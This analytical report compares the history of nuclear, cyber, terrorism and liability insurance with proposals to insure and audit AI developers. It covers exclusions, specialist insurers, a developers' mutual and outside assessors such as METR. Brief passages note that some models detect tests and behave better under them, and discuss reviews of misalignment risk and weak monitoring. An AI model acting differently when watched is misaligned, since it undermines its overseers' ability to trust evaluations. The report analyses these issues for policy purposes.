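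In 1957 a pool of stock companies offered $46.5 million of liability cover per nuclear accident and a pool of mutuals offered another $13.5 million, according to A.D. Little (1977). *NEL-PIA*, an account of the merged stock pools, reports that by January 1976 the pools could cover a single risk for up to $300 million, including property insurance, partly because they passed more than 45% of it to reinsurers overseas. The pools had $140 million available for harm to the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

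Three Mile Island cost the property insurers $300 million, but spreading the loss made it easy to bear. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, calculated that if one accident used up both the property and the liability policy, the pool would owe $460 million, half of it reinsured abroad. The remaining $230 million would be about 4% of a year's profits for the member companies they could examine. Most of those companies' annual reports for 1979 barely mentioned Three Mile Island. The companies were more concerned with the underwriting cycle, the industry's swings between cheap, plentiful cover and expensive, scarce cover. At the cycle's last low point, many insurers' profits had fallen by 40% to 50% within two years.

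Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers' ratings of individual plants correlate with the regulator's reports and with the safety index kept by the industry's own inspection body, INPO. But the pool remains cautious about how much it will risk. Its current limit of $500 million is lower, after inflation, than the $60 million it offered in 1957, which would be worth nearly $700 million today.

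### Did insurers estimate the nuclear risk better than the government?

Trout argues that nuclear insurers' pricing was remarkably accurate. The insurers estimated one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), while the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

Chernick and colleagues, who were consultants to the NRC, inferred the figure of 1 in 400 from the premiums insurers charged in 1981. For property insurance, they assumed that 30% of the premium went to expenses and that 75% of losses came from accidents that used up the full $300 million of cover. A reactor that paid $1 million a year therefore contributed $525,000 towards such accidents, enough to pay for one every 571 years. A reactor that paid $1.75 million contributed enough for one every 327 years. After adjusting for interest and refunds and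 comparing the result with liability premiums, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

By 1981, however, insurers knew about Three Mile Island, the only accident of its kind in 416 reactor-years at large American reactors, so a simple count would have given nearly the same answer. The government had made its estimate four years before the accident. A 1973 calculation, based on the price of the last million dollars of liability cover, had put the insurers' estimate at 1 in 1,700.

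The comparison also mixes different events, since insurers were pricing expensive accidents and the government study covered core melts. Chernick and colleagues warned that the two figures were not strictly comparable. They also assumed that insurers added nothing to the premium for bearing an uncertain risk. If insurers had added 50%, the premiums would have implied a probability of 1 in 600.

Trout's evidence that the insurers were right is an NRC memo, Taylor's (1992) *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*. Taylor reports that the risk at American reactors had fallen since the 1970s, but warns of "large uncertainties" in its absolute level. Taylor does not discuss insurers' estimates.

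A study of near misses, reported by the NRC (1982), gives the insurers better support. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. According to the NRC (1983), INPO replied that this was thirty times too high. But INPO gave reactors credit for improvements made after Three Mile Island, and added the operating years up to 1982 but not the near misses from those years.

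Worldwide experience fits neither estimate well. Sornette and colleagues count three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one in every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. By that measure, the insurers' estimate of 1 in 400 was about 5 to 12 times too high, and the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was 4 to 10 times too low. Overestimating the risk was the safer mistake for companies that have to pay claims, and the insurers' business was profitable. This is good evidence that they were prudent, but not that they were better at measuring the risk.

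### Cyber insurance

Insurers began selling cyber policies in the late 1990s. At first the policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report those, which gave insurers some figures to work with. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that companies usually kept other attacks secret to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

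Insurers assessed applicants mainly through long questionnaires. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if its most important accounts lacked it. Insurers could not see such details, so they based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and better security earned little or no discount. An insurer that demanded a technical assessment risked losing the customer to a competitor with a shorter questionnaire.

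In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced far more claims than they expected from ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. Trout treats the losses of 2020 and 2021 as a side effect of COVID-19, because people working from home were easier to attack. The pandemic probably contributed, but ransomware claims were already surging in 2019.

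Insurers have since improved their methods. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and generally require multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders. A scan can reveal a new flaw months before the next questionnaire. By 2024 claims had returned to roughly their earlier share of premiums. Scanning may have helped, but insurers had also raised prices, lowered coverage limits and added exclusions, which would have improved their results even if attacks had stayed as common.

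Better inspection does not solve the problem of correlated losses. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2025), a think-tank memo, points out that three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers and three companies dominate cloud computing. A home insurer can balance houses in Ohio against houses in Florida because the same hurricane won't hit both. A cyber insurer gains much less by spreading its customers across countries or industries, because those customers run the same software. Reinsurers have the same difficulty.

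The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread across the world within hours and cost about $10 billion, of which insurers paid about $3 billion. Western governments blamed Russia, and some insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. New Jersey courts ruled that the exclusion did not apply to this kind of attack, and Merck and its remaining insurers settled in January 2024. By then, Lloyd's of London had told its underwriters to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks from cyber policies. FDD reports that insurers are generally confident in the new exclusions, although courts have not decided what counts as cyber war.

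These limits leave most of the damage uninsured. White House economists estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, while American cyber insurance claims totaled about $3 billion in 2023. FDD therefore wants the federal government to reinsure the largest cyber losses, as it does for terrorism.

### Terrorism cover after September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers usually charged nothing extra for covering terrorism, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion. Reinsurers soon stopped covering terrorism, which led many insurers to exclude it or charge much more.

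Before the September 11 attacks, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid about $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million, which made each dollar of cover about 275 times as expensive. The price rose because the old one had been far too low, and also because insurers had lost capital and had no agreed way to estimate the chance of another attack. Lenders often require insurance, so some large building projects stalled until Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks.

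### The liability crisis of 1984–86

Premiums for general liability insurance in the United States roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986, from about $6.5 billion to more than $19 billion, in a liability crisis that no single major disaster had set off. Some day-care centres, midwives and towns could not find cover at any price, and some towns closed playgrounds and swimming pools.

In a 1987 article, *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law*, the legal scholar George Priest blamed the crisis on the expansion of tort law. He argued that as courts made companies pay for more kinds of injury, the difference in expected claims between safe and dangerous companies grew. The safer ones left to insure themselves, often through captives, and some markets collapsed through adverse selection.

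The timing of the crisis is hard to reconcile with Priest's theory. Courts had been expanding liability since the 1960s, yet insurers were still cutting prices in the early 1980s. Adverse selection might explain a sudden collapse after a slow build-up, but premiums also levelled off after 1987, while most of the expanded liability law stayed in place. Canada had a similar crisis, although its courts had expanded liability less.

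The economist Ralph Winter emphasised insurers' capital. After heavy losses, an insurer finds it expensive to raise new money because investors suspect that worse losses are coming. It therefore sells less cover at higher prices until its profits have rebuilt its capital. Competition then returns and prices fall. This explains why the crisis began suddenly and why it ended. However, Winter found that in American data, low capital went with high prices in earlier decades but not in the 1980s. He suggested that the shortage of capital might have been among reinsurers, whose finances his data did not include.

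Falling interest rates widened the swing in the underwriting cycle. An insurer that expects to pay a $1 million claim in five years needs $567,000 today if it can earn 12% a year, but $713,000 if it can earn 7%. Rates fell by about that much between 1984 and 1986, enough to justify premiums about a quarter higher. Insurers had also underpriced policies while rates were high to bring in premiums to invest, so part of the increase in premiums corrected that underpricing.

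Nineteen states offered another explanation, alleging that insurers and reinsurers had conspired to remove cover from the standard liability policy. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let much of the case proceed, and the companies later settled. Collusion might explain why so many policies changed in the same way, but hundreds of competing insurers would have struggled to keep prices high for long.

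Changes in the law explain the long-term rise in premiums better than they explain the sudden jump. Courts had made claims larger and harder to predict, which gave insurers and reinsurers good reason to retreat once their losses mounted. The shortage of capital then turned a gradual increase in cost into a crisis.

### Tort reform and "social inflation"

Most state legislatures acted as if Priest were right. Between 1985 and 1988 more than 40 states restricted lawsuits, for example by capping damages for pain and suffering or limiting joint liability. Premiums soon stopped rising across the country, even in states with weak reforms.

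Comparisons between states are more informative. Viscusi, Zeckhauser and colleagues found in 1993 that the reforms reduced what insurers paid out and, less consistently, what they charged. In medicine, Thorpe estimated in 2004 that malpractice premiums were about 17% lower in states that capped awards. States with caps differ from others in other ways too, so the caps may not explain the whole gap. Part of the saving comes from paying badly injured patients less, and some of the hospital studies discussed earlier suggest that caps also led to more injuries, so lower premiums are not purely a gain to society.

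Insurers now blame rising premiums on "social inflation", meaning growth in the cost of claims beyond ordinary inflation. They point to jury awards above $10 million and to investors who pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimated in 2024 that social inflation had increased American liability claims by 57% over a decade.

Consumer groups reply that insurers made the same complaint about social inflation in the 1980s, and that lists of enormous verdicts leave out ordinary cases and judges' later reductions of awards. The term also covers any growth in claim costs that remains after subtracting ordinary inflation. If the adjustment for ordinary inflation misses part of the rising cost of surgery or car repairs, the estimate of social inflation will include increases that juries and lawyers didn't cause.

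Florida restricted lawsuits in 2023 and Georgia did so in 2025. A fair test of these laws would compare premiums there with those in similar states over a full underwriting cycle. Legislatures tend to act when premiums are near their peak, so premiums will probably fall afterwards whether or not the reforms work.

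## Which of these conditions hold for artificial intelligence

Most business insurance policies do not mention artificial intelligence. If a customer is injured by following dangerous advice from a company's chatbot, the company's liability insurer may have to pay, even though it never considered that risk when it set the premium. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurers once covered hacking losses by accident in the same way, then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

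In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees the same pattern repeating with AI, but faster. AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. A badly adjusted vision system on a production line, for example, can approve an entire run of faulty goods, and each item could lead to a separate claim. Insurers have few past losses to help them price that risk, so many want the option to exclude it.

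### Exclusions from ordinary policies

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

| Form | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
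| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

The broadest form, CG 40 47, defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, and excludes any harm "arising out of" it. If a bakery uses a chatbot to write its labels and the chatbot leaves out a nut warning, the insurer could refuse to pay for a customer's allergic reaction. It is less clear whether a vision system creates a "response" when it approves a part, and courts will probably have to decide cases like that.

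Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked state regulators to approve exclusions for AI. Berkley's would exclude any actual or alleged use of the technology. More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a plan from CSIS, a Washington think tank. By April, regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

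An approved exclusion affects customers only once an insurer adds it to their policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, with no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. That number is small in a country with millions of businesses, but most policies renew every year, so exclusions could spread quickly. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) warned of gaps in cover that customers' brokers had not noticed.

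The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, said that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has a commercial reason to want more of it. Some insurers in Britain are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies instead of excluding AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

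CSIS argues that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. This is true of a supplier whose customers demand proof of cover. But many British boiler owners went without insurance in 1870, and many American businesses have no pollution cover today. A company that loses its AI cover may keep using AI, and anyone it injures will have to rely on the company's own assets for compensation.

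### Small policies tied to private standards

A few insurers offer cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. One of its policies covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself, much as Hartford Steam Boiler inspected boilers before insuring them. Beazley's underwriters ask how an applicant governs its AI. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy.

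*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that insurers were specialising. Munich Re emphasises models that become less accurate as conditions change, Armilla emphasises false statements by chatbots, and Coalition emphasises deepfakes. The comparison relies on insurers' public descriptions of their products, and the policies themselves may be narrower, so Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit.

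The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, links insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard covers areas such as security, reliability and privacy, and sets requirements for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company whose agent passes the audit and tests can show the certificate to customers and use it to get insurance.

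This resembles the arrangement between fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in the 1890s. AIUC has a reason to test strictly if it loses money when a certified agent causes harm. Trout, who works for AIUC, says such start-ups help insurers price the risk as well as providing cover. If other insurers bear most of the losses, a start-up that earns fees on every certificate and policy has more reason to be lenient.

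These specialist policies are also small, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per policyholder, according to CSIS. That could cover claims from a few hundred customers who received bad advice from a chatbot, but it would be trivial for a large AI developer.

### What the largest developers can insure

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied in October 2026 to sell its shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes 93 pages of risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) summarises Anthropic's warning that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance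 may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

Companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely. An ordinary copyright lawsuit is better evidence of how little insurance developers have. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. OpenAI's insurance reportedly stops at about $300 million, a fifth of that settlement. Anthropic has also promised to compensate some business partners for certain losses without limit.

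### The historical conditions applied to AI

Insurance and certification worked best where several conditions held at the same time. Many of these conditions hold at least partly for routine failures of deployed AI systems, such as a wrong price or a self-driving car crash. Few hold for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model (one of the most capable general models), such as a biological attack that the model helped someone plan.

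| Condition, with a past example | Routine failures of deployed systems | Catastrophic harm from frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, visible losses (factory fires) | Partly. Crashes are visible, but companies can hide many other errors | No. Nobody has a record of such losses |
| Known causes (scale and corrosion in boilers) | Partly. Testers can reproduce many errors without fully explaining them | No. Experts disagree about how a catastrophe would happen |
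| Inspectable equipment (ships' hulls) | Partly. Tests are cheap, but insurers often cannot see how a client uses a model | Partly. Developers can admit inspectors, but tests may miss rare behaviour |
| Slow technical change (mill sprinklers) | No. Developers replace models within months | No. New models may have new dangerous abilities |
| Clear liability (workers' compensation) | Partly. The developer, the seller and the user may blame each other | No. Courts have not settled who would pay |
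| Losses that pool (scattered factories) | Mostly, unless many clients rely on one model | No. One event could exceed all the premiums |
| Buyers who need cover (classed ships) | Increasingly, because business customers ask for it | No, unless the law requires it |
| Insurers that bear the loss (factory mutuals) | Partly, within low limits and exclusions | No. Insurers avoid knowingly covering it |

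Pooling is the condition most likely to fail suddenly for routine risks. Suppose an insurer charges 10,000 businesses $10,000 a year each for $1 million of cover against AI errors, and 40% of them use the same model. If an update makes that model fail for all of them, the insurer could owe $4 billion, or 40 years of premiums. Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only truly new insurance problem that AI creates. An insurer can limit its exposure by capping its total payout for failures of any one model, but some customers will then go without full compensation.

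CSIS cites a 2025 assessment in which the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, applied Berliner's nine criteria for insurable risks to generative AI. AI failed three because insurers find it too hard to judge the largest possible loss, how often losses will occur and how customers will behave. It also had difficulty meeting most of the other criteria. That verdict is too general, because a policy that pays up to $1 million for a chatbot's mistakes has a known maximum loss, and a busy chatbot can make enough mistakes in a month for an insurer to estimate how often they occur.

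Trout argues that AI is easier to learn about than nuclear power was, because testers can cheaply attack a live model, which nobody could do to a reactor. This argument holds up well for routine failures. If a chatbot offers an unauthorised refund in 3 of 1,000 test conversations, an insurer can estimate the cost of letting it talk to a million customers. But for a biological attack, tests can show that a model gives dangerous advice, not how many people would try to use it or how many would succeed. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

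### The case from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that greater liability would not make many AI systems safer, because developers would buy insurance and the insurers would not know what to require of them. They point to cyber insurers, who relied on questionnaires and rarely rewarded better security. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do worse. When a criminal uses a model to write an attack program, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved, so the insurer cannot count its AI losses.

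Insurers also need to know which precautions work. Cyber insurers sometimes could not learn which safeguards had been in place when an attack succeeded, because the lawyers they hired kept those details off the record. There is even less agreement about which safeguards to require for AI, beyond general ideas such as audits and testing.

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. For other risks, they prefer laws that make companies report incidents, which would give insurers and regulators better data. They praise California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. But the law limits fines to $1 million, even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion of damage, so it can do much more to inform people than to deter developers.

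In the present voluntary market, an AI insurer that examines its clients thoroughly can lose them to a less demanding rival. Cyber insurers did improve their methods after heavy ransomware losses, however, and AI insurers might learn in the same way from frequent, moderate losses, although it would be unsafe for them to wait for a catastrophe before improving.

### Trout's mandate and the developers' mutual

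Trout agrees that insurers will not make frontier AI safer if governments leave the market alone. Developers are competing for customers, and each one pays for safety research that its rivals can copy. Insurers will probably exclude catastrophes from coverage once they notice the risk, and the richest developers will insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks.

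Trout therefore proposes a compulsory insurance law with three main features:

- It would cover only catastrophic harm, because customers and ordinary liability already give developers some reason to prevent routine failures.
- The required cover would be large, so that whoever provided it had a great deal to lose.
- Developers could not satisfy the law with a pure captive, which puts no outsider's money at stake and cannot coordinate the industry.

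The preferred insurer is a mutual that the main developers would own together. They would pay premiums based on their risk and activity, fund shared safety research and inspect each other. If they refused to form a mutual, the government could make insurers provide the cover through a joint company. The nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer.

A single mutual would avoid one of the problems Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because a developer could not escape a difficult inspection by switching to a more lenient insurer. This is a good reason to think a mutual would inspect more seriously than cyber insurers did.

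It is less clear that the mutual could charge the right prices. Trout argues that even crude premiums would help if they rose with the size of a developer's business, because they would make expansion more expensive. Suppose two developers each earn $20 billion a year and pay a premium of 1%, or $200 million. One then spends $100 million on safeguards that halve its risk. If the mutual cannot measure the improvement, both still pay $200 million, and the more careful developer is $100 million worse off. The premium may slow the industry down, but it does not reward either developer for being more careful.

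The number of members matters too. If five developers split a $10 billion loss equally, the one that caused it would pay $2 billion, or 20%. Under the American nuclear scheme, the owner of a single reactor would pay only 1% of a loss that size. A small mutual would therefore give each developer a stronger incentive to be careful, but it would have few members to share a much larger loss. A catastrophe might also frighten customers and investors away from all five developers just when the mutual needed the developers' money.

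A mutual also needs a credible penalty. Nuclear operators take their industry's inspectors seriously partly because a federal regulator can revoke a reactor's licence. Trout notes that antitrust law would stop the mutual from arbitrarily excluding a developer. Even a justified expulsion would achieve little unless the government stopped the developer from operating without insurance. Members could also use safety rules to delay a new competitor, as McDonnell & Miller used the boiler code against Hydrolevel.

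The mandate is therefore more convincing as a way to fund independent inspection than to price catastrophe accurately. Trout's employer could benefit from laws that increase demand for AI insurance, but Trout did the research before taking the job, with support from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and another non-profit. Schwarcz, whose conclusions Trout disputes, also commented on the research.

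### Other proposals and their historical models

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat the training and release of advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, which would make developers strictly liable. Courts could add the punitive damages described earlier for uninsurable risks, even if the developer had not acted maliciously. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities.

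Apart from the constitutional limits on punitive damages, the main difficulty with strict liability is misuse by other people. A quarry is plainly responsible when its explosives damage a house, but if a criminal uses a model to attack a water plant, a court might decide that the criminal alone caused the harm. Strict liability would then achieve little unless courts or legislators also made developers responsible for misuse they could foresee.

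GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes an "insurance stack" of eight parts: incident data, catastrophe modelling, standards, contract design, client selection, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. Its historical models include UL and the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists have since the 1980s studied insurers' files on closed malpractice cases to learn how patients were harmed. GovAI thinks that AI insurance policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates.

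The anaesthesia example is encouraging because insurers' files helped doctors find specific dangers, such as undetected breathing problems. But this method relied on thousands of past injuries, so it suits AI agents' routine mistakes better than catastrophes. For catastrophes, GovAI suggests a mutual insurer for developers, special liability rules, government backstops and catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Earthquake bonds can use an earthquake's measured strength as the test. An AI bond would need an equally clear test for whether a model had caused the disaster.

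CSIS makes four recommendations. The first is a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots report near misses confidentially. CSIS calls this the cheapest of the four and says the others depend on it. It also wants state and federal officials to discuss insurers' exclusions before the wording becomes standard, and governments to license independent organisations that verify developers' safety measures. Finally, it wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic losses, similar to the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power.

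CSIS wants AI to be adopted faster and made safer, but a government backstop could speed up adoption without improving safety. If the government covered large losses for free, developers would have more reason to release models but no more reason to secure them. A fee that rose with each developer's risk would avoid this, but officials would face the same pricing problem as the mutual. CSIS's figures on demand also deserve some caution. It reports that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but there must have been few such suits before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The data come from Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance.

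California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. In an early version, a certified developer would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Europe's notified bodies for medical devices and the classification societies that inspect ships for governments have a similar public role. Hadfield and Clark had described a broader version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), with licensed private regulators competing to oversee companies. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

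Under the early version of SB 813, a lenient certifier could have done more harm than an ordinary one, because its certificate would have reduced the developer's liability as well as misled the public. Victims of a certified model might have recovered nothing. CSIS's verifiers would be safer if insurers relied on them, because an insurer that pays claims will learn to distrust a certifier whose clients keep causing losses. This works only if losses are frequent enough to reveal the pattern.

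### Who audits the developers

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. Developers have already begun to admit outside assessors voluntarily:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 |
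| Assessors | Six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over publication | Cannot veto reports, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

In both cases the developer chose its assessors. METR relies on donations and has traditionally taken no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Not being paid by developers removes the direct conflict of interest that UL has when its clients pay it. But METR cannot do this work without access, so it still has a reason to avoid offending developers. Goodfire sells tools for examining AI models, and its investors include Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

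Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is more accurate about the staff's access than about their authority. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and they work for an agency that can order changes. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

That criticism can still be valuable. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. It also called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which suggests that it was not simply trying to please Anthropic.

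Redaction can also conceal weaknesses. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the review led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer or court that saw only the public evidence might have judged the monitoring too favourably. One remedy would be to give the full report to a regulator, and to any insurer covering the developer, under a duty of confidentiality.

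Illinois could further reduce the conflict of interest by doing what the Gujarat experiment did: choosing auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and checking their work with surprise re-tests. Random selection works best with many qualified auditors, and Gujarat had enough to audit hundreds of plants. Very few organisations can examine a frontier model, and one of them, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Until more organisations can do this work, re-tests by a government laboratory may be easier to arrange than random selection.
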